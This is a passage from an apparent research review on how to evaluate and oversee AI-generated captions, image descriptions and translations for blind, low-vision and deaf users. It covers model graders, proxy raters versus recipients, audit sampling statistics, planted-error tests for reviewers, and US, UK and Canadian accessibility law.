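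On safety questions, such as whether a path is clear, accuracy rose from 46.5% before any training to 75.1%, which still left a quarter of the answers wrong. On questions about using tools and appliances, the original model scored 75.4% and PAVE only 62.3%. Li and colleagues explain that the original model often listed several possible actions, such as pressing a button and pulling a handle, and the grader accepted the answer if one of them was right. A correctness mark of 1 therefore doesn't always mean the user could act on the answer.

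PAVE's answers were also about 38% shorter. That saves listening time, but some may be too short. In one example, a person was standing in the way of an escalator, and the user asked whether the approach was clear. PAVE answered "No" and got full marks for quality. The BLV participants in Kim's study had asked for concrete directions and distances. Someone who hears only "No" can't tell whether to wait, step to one side or turn back.

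A BLV person might have pointed this out, but Li and colleagues report no BLV ratings of the trained models' answers. GPT-4o mini did the final scoring.

### Other ways to involve recipients

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) involved blind people closer to the end of the process. For *Sightation*, a dataset of diagram descriptions, sighted people assessed model-written descriptions, and blind and low-vision (BLV) educators then checked the results. An educator who can't see a diagram still knows the subject and what students find confusing. She would notice if a description gave a triangle angles that added up to 200 degrees, but would have no reason to notice if it swapped two bars in a rainfall chart.

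Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues guided a model's photo descriptions with questions that blind people had already asked. For each new photo, their system finds the four most similar photos in a collection of 491 and gives the model the questions that came with them. In a test on 92 photos, the descriptions answered the user's actual question 70 times with this guidance and 58 times without it. The three researchers who judged the descriptions preferred the guided ones in 54% of cases and the unguided ones in 21%.

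This method needs no extra training, and the guidance comes from recipients. But it can only help the model decide what to mention, not get the details right. For one photo showing a temperature of 75 degrees, the guided description gave 77 and the unguided one gave 73. Past questions are also an incomplete record of what people need, because some blind users avoid asking questions whose answers they can't check.

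In other projects, community members set the standard for AI-generated pictures that represent them to the public. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with ten BLV people in the UK on pictures of guide canes and braille notetakers. Participants knew these devices from use, but most depended on written descriptions and sighted partners to know what the pictures showed. The researchers turned participants' comments into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the braille is raised and in cells with two columns and three or four rows. A language model's own criteria for the notetaker required a screen "for visual feedback", which a blind user couldn't use.

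Johnson and colleagues left out any criterion on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. This made the checklist easier to apply, but a model trained on it would get no guidance on the disputed points. The participants were also judging someone else's account of each picture, so if a partner or a written description did not mention that the braille was impossible, they could not object to it.

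*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a method that avoids checklists. In Kenya, an organisation for people with vision impairments chose 400 photos that showed its members as they wished to appear. The project's leader consulted more than 50 members and then rated about 300 AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers had first asked community leaders to choose between two pictures, as is often done in preference training. The leaders found many choices difficult, for example when one picture made a disabled person look childish and the other left out the disability.

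On new pictures, a model trained on the Kenyan ratings put about 61 pairs in 100 in the same order as the leader did (τ = 0.22). The same model without this training had a τ of −0.05, so a few hundred ratings clearly helped. But the best general-purpose metric scored 0.15, and the trained model's lead over it could be due to chance. When the leader rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

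### Models as graders

The work that led to PAVE used GPT-4o mini for six tasks. For VL-GUIDEDATA, it wrote the requests, polished the directions and scored the training examples. For PAVE, it approved the reference answers, supplied the reward and scored the test. BLV participants had complained about the warnings it added, but it was still used to judge what was good for BLV users. If it consistently overrates one-word answers, training will produce more of them and the test score will rise.

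Replacing it with a newer model might not solve this. Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that current models preferred their own output to better human work. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by using Gemini to rewrite the reference answers and GPT-4o mini to judge them. They could also have reduced it in the final test by using a model that had played no part in training.

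Graders can also make the same errors as the models they grade. Kim and colleagues noticed that vision-language models sometimes give clock directions from the picture's point of view instead of the walker's. A grader that makes the same mistake would approve the wrong direction.

A grader can have a high agreement rate and still perform badly. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the BLV participants' criteria to 50 new pictures of braille notetakers, and it agreed with a human annotator 82% of the time. But the annotator had rejected 92% of the pictures, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed more often. Judging by the published rates, the annotator had rejected about three-quarters of the pictures GPT-4o approved. GPT-4o agreed with the annotator only 39% of the time on whether the braille had a valid layout, so as a training reward it would often have approved unreadable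 braille.

### Dividing the work

PAVE's formula already separates correctness (C) from quality (S), so different people could judge each. Someone who can see the video should judge C, and BLV people should judge S. BLV people would compare only answers that had passed the correctness check, so they could not favor a clear but false one. PAVE could use such ratings with little change, because it already trains on groups of eight correct answers if their quality scores differ by at least 2 points.

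BLV people could also choose t, and set it higher for a pill than for a tin of soup. The people who check the source would then have to record when the model's frames are too poor to answer from, so that abstaining counts as correct in those cases.

BLV people could not rate every answer, because eight answers to each of PAVE's 2,389 training questions make 19,112 in a single pass. A model would still have to learn from a sample of their ratings and predict the rest, and the Kenyan results suggest its predictions could be rough. It would therefore make sense to keep some BLV ratings out of training and use them to test the finished system.

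The people who check the source also make mistakes, as the two answers about crossing the street show. A second checker could catch some of them, at extra cost. The grader also needs rechecking as training changes the model's answers.

Omissions are harder to deal with, because noticing one takes knowledge of both the source and what the recipient needs. Suppose a user asks what is in a tin labelled "beans in chilli sauce", and the model answers "beans". The sighted checker marks the answer correct because the tin does contain beans and the sauce doesn't seem worth mentioning. The BLV rater can't eat chilli but doesn't know to ask about it, so they give the answer a high score for being short and clear.

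## Whose preferences should decide

The blind rater who gave the description "beans" a high score would have objected if she had known that the tin also contained chilli, which she can't eat. A developer has to choose whether to use the rating she gave or the one she would have given with that knowledge, and may also want to consult describers, disability organisations or the people who appear in photos.

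### Who could decide

The simplest policy is to follow the ratings that recipients give. Alharbi and colleagues treat blind people as experts because they deal with access problems every day. A blind person rating a description of a tin of food knows what she plans to cook and how long she is willing to listen, so a developer needs a good reason to overrule her. But she also rewards fluent mistakes, because she cannot tell from experience what is in the tin. This may be a reason to give her more information rather than to replace her as the rater.

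A developer could instead aim for what recipients would prefer if they knew the source. Medicine has a similar rule, called *substituted judgment*, which says that when a patient can't decide, a relative should choose what the patient would have chosen. This gives the right result for the tin. But someone has to work out what the recipient would have wanted, and may assume that she shares their tastes. Developers can often avoid this problem, because a researcher can tell the blind rater about the chilli and ask her to rate the answer again, whereas a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient. Nobody then has to guess her opinion, though she still has to rely on a sighted person's account of the tin.

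Trained proxies can judge by professional standards instead of personal preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that raters in preference training usually apply standards that suit the task, such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would want as users, and that the model learns those standards. A captioning system could likewise learn the standards of a good interpreter, who relays an insult even if she dislikes it.

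Many professionals have never needed the service they provide. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) points out that describers often decide whether to mention a person's appearance, and often don't use screen readers themselves. When a white British describer narrated the film *Black Panther*, critics objected. A profession can have users help rewrite its standards, but then much of the authority comes from the users.

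A disability-led organisation can set criteria for a whole group, as one in Kenya did for pictures of its members. It can negotiate with a company and answer to its members, which scattered raters can't do. But it may overlook some of them. Bennett and colleagues mention a presentation at the National Federation of the Blind's 2020 convention in which Black blind activists described racism from other blind people. An organisation with few Black members could easily write poor rules for mentioning race. It could reply that a technology company would probably do no better, and that members can at least challenge the rules it publishes.

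The speaker, author or person in the picture also has a stake. A politician doesn't want captions to include a promise she never made, and a trans man doesn't want to be described as a woman. But a politician with full control over the captions could remove an embarrassing remark that hearing viewers would still hear. She should be able to insist on accurate captions, but not on captions that make her look better to deaf viewers than to everyone else.

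### How well people predict each other's choices

The case for proxies depends partly on how well they predict what recipients want. The largest body of evidence on such predictions comes from medicine. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and a relative or other representative guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right 68% of the time. Representatives whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

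Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that physicians guessed even less accurately in several studies. They also tested a rule that ignored the individual patient and predicted that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the representatives 78.4%.

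Representatives can also agree with patients most of the time without knowing much about their individual wishes. In a study of emergency stroke treatment whose main title is the same as the review's, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their representatives guessed correctly in 96% of cases, but a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right in 97.5%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

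Later findings are similar. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) found that representatives' predictions had a median accuracy of 71% across studies of decisions about dementia. Some of those studies did find that prior discussion helped. In one study of only 14 pairs, all the representatives who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

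In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared 667 Swiss people's guesses about their partners' end-of-life wishes with the partners' own answers. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% guessed correctly, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people tried to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come from different attitudes to risk.

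These results apply only partly to captions and descriptions, because deciding whether someone would want a ventilator is harder than choosing between two captions, and a developer usually needs to know what a group wants, not one person. But a relative may have known the patient for decades, while a paid rater may never have met a blind person. In a more directly relevant study by Kreiss and colleagues, sighted and blind raters partly agreed about accurate descriptions. The main lesson from the medical studies is that proxies can be confident and wrong, especially about risk. The success of the crude rule also suggests that a developer could learn more from a modest survey of recipients than from thousands of proxy ratings.

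Some researchers want AI to predict each patient's wishes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that relatives often guess wrongly and find the task very stressful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to training a language model on a patient's digital records, because people can read the records directly if they show what the patient wanted, and if they don't, the model can only produce a plausible guess. The objection is weaker for image descriptions. A user who has cut off hundreds of long descriptions has left useful evidence that no person will read through, although an app can also ask her what she prefers.

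Consulting people about their preferences has value apart from accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decision is made or who makes it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced representatives supported the idea of a computer predicting a patient's preferences, but a major theme of the interviews was that representatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. A blind person might similarly agree with the choices a company made for her and still object that it never asked her.

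### Blindfolds and outsiders' judgments

Blindfolding sighted raters or having hearing raters turn off the sound may not make them better proxies. *Disability Simulations* (Silverman, 2017) describes experiments in which sighted students did simple tasks, some of them blindfolded. Afterwards, about half of the blindfolded students thought that blind people have trouble living independently, compared with about a third of the others. *Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) found that simulated impairments made students feel warmer towards disabled people, but also more helpless and embarrassed. Their attitudes towards interacting with disabled people did not improve.

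A blindfold imitates the first few minutes of blindness, without the skills that people develop over years. A blindfolded rater might want a slow, reassuring description that an experienced screen reader user would find tedious. Teaching raters those skills may work better than blindfolding them. Silverman had therapy students learn to use a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with one hand and some aids. Afterwards, the students thought people with such disabilities were happier and healthier than they had assumed. These experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show that screen reader lessons would improve ratings of image descriptions, but a developer could easily test that.

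Research on quality of life gives another reason to be careful with outsiders' opinions. *Physicians’ perceptions of people with disability and their health* surveyed 714 US doctors, and 82.4% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites interviews by Albrecht and Devlieger in which 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. The two figures are compatible, since a good quality of life can still be below average.

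Direct comparisons are more informative. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, patients typically value their own state of health more highly than healthy people do when imagining it. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* explains that healthy people concentrate on what would change and underestimate how well people adapt. A sighted person writing rating instructions could make the same mistake by thinking about what she would miss, such as the colours of a sunset, when the blind reader wants to know who is in the photo. This research is only suggestive, though, because judging a whole life is very different from judging a caption.

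### What counts as an error

Proxies often misjudge what recipients want, so it makes sense to limit them to questions of fact. People with access to the source would decide whether an output is true, and recipients would decide what is relevant and how much risk of error they can accept. A study that Alharbi and colleagues cite supports leaving risk to recipients. Blind people in that study tolerated low-risk errors when finding their way indoors, but not errors that could carry social stigma, such as misreading the gender sign on a bathroom door, which a sighted checker might count as one wrong word.

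A checker can't always recognise an error without knowing what the output is for. If a captioner turns a rambling answer into one clear sentence, two checkers who know exactly what the speaker said can still disagree about the caption. One who expects every word will mark many omissions, while one who expects the main point will mark none.

Viewers have to decide which standard applies, and their answer may depend on the programme. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers preferred verbatim captions with a short delay to edited ones with a longer delay, though they still appreciated human editing if the delay was small. In another study they cite, showing fewer captions during sports broadcasts helped viewers follow the game because less text blocked the screen. In a third study, researchers had a language model edit the captions in case verbatim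 text was overwhelming, but slowing down the video and keeping every word helped more.

Swearing raises the same question. A captioner who replaces a swear word with a milder one keeps the literal message but changes how angry the speaker seems. Deaf adults should be able to read any swear word that hearing viewers can hear, and if the broadcaster has bleeped it, the caption should show a bleep. A deaf parent may want a filter for her children, but a transcriber who cleans up the language out of politeness imposes that filter on every deaf viewer, including adults.

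Sometimes the speaker makes the mistake. A doctor on a video call might say "fifteen milligrams" when the prescription is for fifty. A system that "corrects" the caption to fifty gives the patient the right dose but misreports what the doctor said. The patient should see "fifteen", because the mismatch with the prescription gives her a reason to ask about the dose. Written instructions allow a better option, because the translator can point out the problem to the nurse before the patient receives anything.

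The division of work can still succeed if recipients first say what the output is for and which errors and omissions would be serious. People with access to the source would then check outputs against those criteria, and recipients would choose among the outputs that passed. Garg and colleagues did much of this when they surveyed blind and low-vision (BLV) people about product descriptions before sighted researchers marked the models' captions.

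Even then, recipients can't list everything they might need to know. A standing instruction to report ingredients that people commonly avoid would help someone who can't eat chilli, but it wouldn't cover a dent or a recall notice on another tin. The person who can see the tin has to judge what is unusual enough to mention, so she needs some say in what is relevant too.

### Naming race, gender and disability

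Even someone who can see a photo of a person may not know the relevant facts. She can see dark skin, short hair and a white cane, but not how the person identifies, which the person in the photo knows best.

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary or transgender. They had both read descriptions and been described by others, and 19 knew of times when someone had misrepresented them. They wanted to know what other people looked like much more often than they described their own appearance. Of the 22 who posted photos at least monthly, only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities to people they knew.

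Part of this difference is harmless, because participants assumed their friends knew what they looked like. Of the 19 who didn't usually describe their appearance, 16 would consider it when speaking about race, gender or disability. But some participants worried that describing appearance in every photo would give it too much emphasis or pressure people to reveal more than they wanted. A developer who asked participants only what they wanted as readers would miss these concerns.

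Leaving appearance out can also cause problems. One participant, a Black deafblind man, disagreed online with a Black activist without knowing she was a woman. She told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. Nineteen participants considered such information especially important when the conversation was about identity.

If a describer couldn't confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details to identity labels. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photo of a person with a short mohawk and a cane. A describer who knows how the person identifies can write "a Black, disabled, non-binary person", while one who doesn't can write "a person with darker skin". For friends, the person's name, Leila, may be enough. A sighted checker could find all three descriptions consistent with the photo, but to choose between them she would need to know the audience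 and what the describer knew about Leila.

Some participants questioned the preference for visible details. One asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who doesn't perceive colour. Two thought that a sighted describer who makes an assumption about someone's identity should share it, so that blind people get the same information. This is a serious argument for equal access, but a model can repeat the same wrong label to every blind reader, whereas a sighted viewer's private guess affects only that viewer's impression.

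Participants disagreed about whether AI should describe these traits at all. Six favoured releasing such descriptions, nine wanted companies to address their concerns first, and ten doubted that the descriptions were appropriate given existing discrimination. Bennett and colleagues recruited through activist groups, so other blind people may be less worried. Someone's face still doesn't reveal their gender identity, even though models have improved since 2021. Almost all participants (24) wanted people in photos to have control over how AI describes them, including by opting out. One suggestion was to let people opt in to having a platform use details from their profile, such as their pronouns. The person in the photo would then choose the labels, and readers could still ask about clothes, hair or a cane.

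### When recipients disagree

Asking recipients doesn't produce a single answer either. Caption ratings varied widely between viewers, and BLV people disagree about how much detail they want. Suppose 60% of an app's users want descriptions of 10 words and 40% want 50 words. A description of the preferred length is worth 1 to a user, and its value falls evenly to 0 as the length moves 40 words away. (These numbers are invented.)

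| Policy | Length | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of preferred lengths | 26 words | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Majority rule | 10 words | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| User setting, everyone uses it | 10 or 50 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User setting, short by default, half of the 40% change it | 10 or 50 words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Nobody prefers the average length, but it gives the minority a description closer to the length they want. It would also have a higher average value than the majority's choice if small departures from the preferred length hardly mattered and large ones mattered a lot. For example, if the loss grew with the square of the distance from the preferred length, the 26-word description would have an average value of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the short one.

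Ordinary preference training may produce majority rule without anyone choosing it. If every user picks the length they prefer, short descriptions win 60% of comparisons. Strong training can then make nearly all descriptions short, as it made the label reader answer almost every time.

Counting choices also ignores how much each choice matters. A listener can stop a long description early, but she can't get missing details from a short one. Suppose 60% of people want a short description and 40% want a long one, and getting the length they want is worth 1. If a long description is worth 0.8 to people who wanted a short one, and a short one is worth 0.2 to people who wanted a long one, giving everyone the long version has an average value of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the short version. An app can often avoid the choice by giving a short answer first and offering more.

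Settings work well for length, text size and colour, and perhaps for hiding swear words. Thompson and colleagues cite research that found cultural differences in how deaf and hard-of-hearing people in North America and South Korea customised captions. But many people never change a setting, so the developer still has to choose a good default. The same person may want a ten-word description while looking for a tin and a fifty-word one while looking at a family photo.

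Some matters can't be left to user settings. No user would choose a wrong dose or a missing "not", so accuracy needs a common minimum. A user can set her own threshold for risky answers, but only if the system's stated confidence is reliable. Captions on a shared screen in a lecture hall have to suit everyone watching. A reader's setting shouldn't allow an app to guess the gender of someone who has opted out, because the guess affects that person. A setting also can't add an ability that the developer never paid to train, such as reading braille or translating accurately into Somali.

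### When people are used to poor access

One of Bennett's participants supported AI descriptions of appearance even if some were wrong, saying, "I favor something rather than nothing." Many recipients have had years of bad captions or no descriptions, so a high rating may only mean that an output is better than what they are used to.

How a viewer's low expectations affect training depends on the kind of rating. If they add one point to every caption she rates, they don't change her choice between any two captions, or a reward model trained on such choices. But a company that uses her average score to decide whether its captions are good enough will be too easily satisfied. In the pilot study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, DHH viewers still rated professional captions well above live ones. Including a few excellent examples in a survey could therefore help show how much captions could improve.

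Poor alternatives can also change what people choose. In the earlier medicine example, a correct reading was worth 1 and a wrong one −5. If v is the value of getting no answer from the app, a recipient should want an answer only if its chance of being correct exceeds (5 + v)/6.

| What happens if the app doesn't answer | Value v | Lowest acceptable chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer reads the label | 0.5 | 92% |
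| She waits at no cost | 0 | 83% |
| She misses a dose she needs | −2 | 50% |

A woman with no other help who accepts an app that is right 60% of the time understands her interests and is making a reasonable choice between two bad options. A developer would be wrong to conclude from her choice that 60% is good enough, because she would want much higher accuracy if she could call a volunteer.

Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people hold only because better options are unavailable. A developer could easily use this idea to dismiss any inconvenient rating from a disabled person. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences supports blanket claims that disabled people's judgments of their own quality of life are distorted.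 The same caution seems right for ratings of captions and descriptions. A developer who suspects that low expectations have affected a rating can ask the recipient what she would choose if a good interpreter or describer were available. If she still prefers the AI, perhaps because it is private and never gets impatient, the developer has no reason to discount her answer.

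## Checks by reviewers, auditors and the law

Recipients can say how much risk of error they will accept, but someone has to compare outputs with the source to find out how much risk they are taking. That person can review an output before the recipient gets it, which protects that recipient, or check a sample afterwards, which shows how often the system goes wrong. A hospital usually has time to review a patient's instruction sheet before handing it over. Live captions and answers about a photo have to arrive within seconds, so reviewers can generally check them only afterwards.

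### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen answers from a label-reading app with the photos and finds no critical errors. The app may still make some. If a share p of all its answers contain a critical error, the chance that 300 answers contain none is

(1 − p)^300

If an app's critical error rate, p, is 1%, the chance of a clean sample is 4.9%. An app with a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the *95% upper bound*. If the app gives a million answers, the clean sample is compatible with up to 10,000 critical errors.

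If an auditor finds no critical errors in a sample, the upper bound on the critical error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 outputs with no critical errors, and still allows for up to 1,000 critical errors in a million. If she finds one critical error among 300 outputs, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. She also needs a new sample after each major update.

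All this assumes that the auditor recognises every critical error she sees. If she catches only 60% of them, her clean sample shows only that the errors she would catch occur in at most 1% of answers. The upper bound for all critical errors is then 1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.7%, which is up to nearly 17,000 per million answers.

### Checking medicine labels more often

A random sample contains few of the outputs that can do the most harm. Suppose 20,000 of the app's million answers are about medicines and the auditor can make 3,000 checks. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the number of critical errors remaining in each group if she finds none.

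| How she chooses 3,000 answers | Medicine answers checked | Possible errors in 20,000 medicine answers | Possible errors in 980,000 other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 60 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Half from each group | 1,500 | 40 | 1,960 |

Splitting the sample could let through about twice as many errors in the other answers, but far fewer wrong doses. This is worthwhile if a wrong dose usually does much more harm than a mistake about a tin of soup.

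The auditor can also check more often where errors are likely, such as in blurred photos, recordings with long pauses and translations into Somali. She must then weight the results to get an overall error rate. If medicine answers make up 2% of all answers, and 30 of the 1,500 medicine answers she checks are wrong (2%) and 3 of the 1,500 others (0.2%), the overall rate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.24%. Dividing 33 errors by 3,000 checks would give 1.1%. She should still choose part of the sample at random, because some errors will be in places that nobody suspected.

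An auditor can't check an AI's answer about a photo without seeing the photo, but many blind people use AI for sensitive documents because they don't want a person to see them. A company could ask users for permission to review their photos, or pay blind testers to photograph their own medicines. The users who agree and the testers might take clearer photos than other users do, which would make the app look safer than it is.

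### What reviewers miss

Being able to see the source doesn't guarantee a good review. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) studied 12 staff members whose offices provide accessible course materials. The staff described figures from research papers on human-computer interaction, a subject most of them knew little about. They wrote the first descriptions alone and later ones with ChatGPT-4o. Eleven experts in the subject then rated a selection of both.

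The experts gave the AI-assisted descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.73 for those the staff wrote alone. With AI, everyone described four figures within 20 minutes, whereas without it everyone used the full 50 minutes and two people didn't finish.

However, the staff did little reviewing. About 65% of their interactions with ChatGPT asked it to write a description, and fewer than 10% asked for improvements. They didn't check the descriptions against the papers in any detail, and those who knew least about the subject tended to accept whatever the AI wrote. One description of classroom diagrams put every yellow dot, which marked a device, near the centre of a group of desks. An expert saw that some dots were at the far end and assumed the AI had made the mistake and the human author had missed it.

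The higher ratings therefore seem to come mostly from the AI's writing, not from people correcting it. However, everyone worked without AI first, so practice may have improved the second set. The researchers also chose the most consistent descriptions for the experts to rate, and no blind people rated them. On moderately complex figures, the staff's own descriptions scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.43 against 4.27).

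Confidence was a poor guide to quality. When staff wrote alone, their confidence correlated at −0.33 with the experts' ratings, so the more confident writers tended to get lower scores. When they wrote with AI, the correlation was 0.11. A manager therefore can't rely on reviewers' stated confidence to judge whether they are catching errors.

The DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested* describes an informal test by an organisation that works on accessible publishing. Three AI services, now several generations old, described pictures from a science textbook, and all three made errors. One description placed a plant in a garden that wasn't in the picture, and another reversed the direction of the light. Asking the same service again mostly changed the wording. The DAISY Consortium concludes that a person should check every description before publication.

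A reviewer who reads "a plant in a garden" before looking at the picture may easily accept the description. Raees and colleagues cite earlier studies in which authors trusted AI descriptions too much and rarely corrected them. A pharmacist could avoid some of these mistakes by writing down the dose from the label before reading the app's answer.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. It alters correct outputs, for example by changing 100 mg to 200 mg or deleting a "not", and mixes them with the ordinary work. Airports similarly test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags.

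Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. If they find no errors in a sample of 300 answers, the upper bound on the error rate could be from 1.4% to 2.2%. If they had caught 120 of 200 planted errors instead, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 53–67%.

Errors planted to test reviewers must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Misspelled words would be a poor test if the system's own mistakes are fluent. It is better to reuse errors that auditors have already found in the system's work. The organisation also has to remove every planted error before release, including those that reviewers miss, because a planted error in a dose would be just as dangerous to a patient as a real one.

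There seem to be no published studies that use planted errors to test professional reviewers of captions, descriptions or translations. Ki and colleagues planted errors in translations, but to test people who couldn't read the language. The nearest example from a regulator is from Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, which asked broadcasters to measure the quality of their own live subtitles and arranged for a university team to validate the results, according to its *Measuring the quality of live subtitling*. This kind of check can reveal that a broadcaster rated its own subtitles too generously, but not an error that both the broadcaster and the university team missed.

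### Complaints from people who can't see the error

Most complaint systems depend on someone noticing a problem. In the United States, a viewer can complain about captions to the broadcaster or cable company, or to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The federal regulation *Closed captioning of televised video programming* (eCFR) requires a complaint to the FCC to name the programme, give the date and time, state which rule the captions broke and describe the problem in detail. The viewer has 60 days to send it.

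Complaints work for captions that are late, garbled or missing. But a deaf viewer has no reason to complain about a fluent caption that leaves out a "not". If the FCC sees a pattern of possible violations, it can ask the company to explain, and later require a plan and spot checks. Captions with convincing errors may produce too few complaints to form a pattern.

The rule doesn't require the person complaining to be deaf, so a hearing viewer who has the captions on can report the missing "not". Companies could make this easier with a button that sends the last 30 seconds of sound and captions to a checker. Deaf viewers could also use it to ask for a check of something important, without having to claim it was wrong.

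Hospitals could similarly compare a patient's translated instructions with the original when she returns with worse symptoms, even if she hasn't complained about the translation. When an auditor finds a wrong dose, the hospital could search for other patients whose instructions contain the same mistake and call them. To do this, it needs to keep the originals, the translations and each patient's contact details.

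Ofcom advises broadcasters and streaming services not to rely only on complaints. Its guidelines suggest audience panels, user tests and regular research with disabled people. These methods are good for finding delays, layout problems and missing sound effects, but a panel of deaf viewers would also need someone who can hear the programme to find plausible but wrong captions.

### What the law requires

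A law can require that an output exist, that it be correct, or that a qualified person check it. The table compares the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | Must the output exist? | Must it be correct? | Must a qualified person check it? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US television captions | Yes, with many exemptions | Yes, apart from minor errors | No | FCC only |
| UK television subtitles | On a share of programmes | Poor subtitles may not count towards the quota | Recommended | Ofcom |
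| Canadian television captions | Yes | Live English captions have an accuracy target | Trained evaluators score samples | Broadcasting regulator |
| US health-care translations | Providers must take reasonable steps | Yes | Yes, for important or technical texts | Federal health department |
| European Accessibility Act | Yes, for covered products and services | No specific accuracy test | No | National authorities |
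| Web accessibility guidelines | Yes | Text must serve the same purpose as the picture | No | Depends on the law that adopts them |

US television captions must match the spoken words, keep up with the speech, run through the whole programme and not cover important parts of the picture. The FCC makes allowances for live programmes and excuses minor errors. FCC (2014) describes the standards as "non-quantitative", so there is no pass mark. To decide whether an error is minor, the FCC considers how understandable the programme was despite it. A caption that omits a "not" can be understandable and still mislead the viewer.

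Programmers can certify either that their captions meet the standards or that they follow a list of best practices. For companies that caption live programmes, the best practices include regular sample audits and a simple way to calculate accuracy. In the official example, 70 errors in 7,000 words give a score of 99%, and the score would be the same whether the errors were missing "nots" or misspelled words. The Federal Register's *Closed Captioning of Internet Protocol-Delivered Video Programming* (2012) extends the quality requirement online, where captions must be at least as good as they were on television.

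Only the FCC can enforce the television rule, since viewers have no right to sue under it. In August 2026 the FCC adopted changes that would exempt some companies from registering and certifying, including those that supply programmes only to exempt public-access channels. Winslow (2026) reports in *FCC Exempts Public Access Channels from Closed Captioning* that these changes needed further approval before they could take effect.

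UK broadcasters must subtitle a share of their programmes, and Ofcom considers quality when it decides whether subtitles count towards that share. Its guidelines recommend trained staff, checks of recorded programmes before broadcast and regular reviews afterwards. They also recommend an average delay of no more than 4.5 seconds for live subtitles. The US rule sets no such limit, and the American captions in the Gallaudet study were 8.5 seconds late on average.

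Thompson and colleagues list the UK and Canada among the countries whose regulators have adopted NER, the metric in which trained people grade each error. Ofcom (2014) published the first of four planned reports on the accuracy, speed and delay of live subtitles. Its current guidelines encourage "quantitative models" but set no pass mark, whereas Canada uses a pass mark of 98. A Canadian broadcaster therefore needs evaluators who can hear the programme, which benefits deaf viewers.

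Streaming services in the UK had no legal duty to provide subtitles until the Media Act 2024. The draft code from Ofcom (2026) covers services with more than 500,000 average monthly UK users, and those that public broadcasters use to meet their public duties. These services would have to subtitle 20% of their programme hours from the first anniversary of the final code, rising to 80% from the fourth. Ofcom would judge accuracy case by case. The consultation ran until 7 August 2026, and Ofcom (2026) expected to publish the final code later that year, so the first quota cannot apply before August 2027.

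The US health-care rule comes closest to protecting someone who can't check a translation. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the eCFR, allows covered health-care providers to use machine translation, but requires a qualified human translator to review it when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex, technical or non-literal. Instructions for taking a medicine would almost certainly need this review.

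The rules also cover discrimination that a hospital did not intend, as the National Health Law Program (2024) explains. The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces them. In June 2026 it announced that it would stop enforcing parts of the wider regulation that a court had struck down. According to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026), those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination. The requirement for human review was still in the regulation in July.

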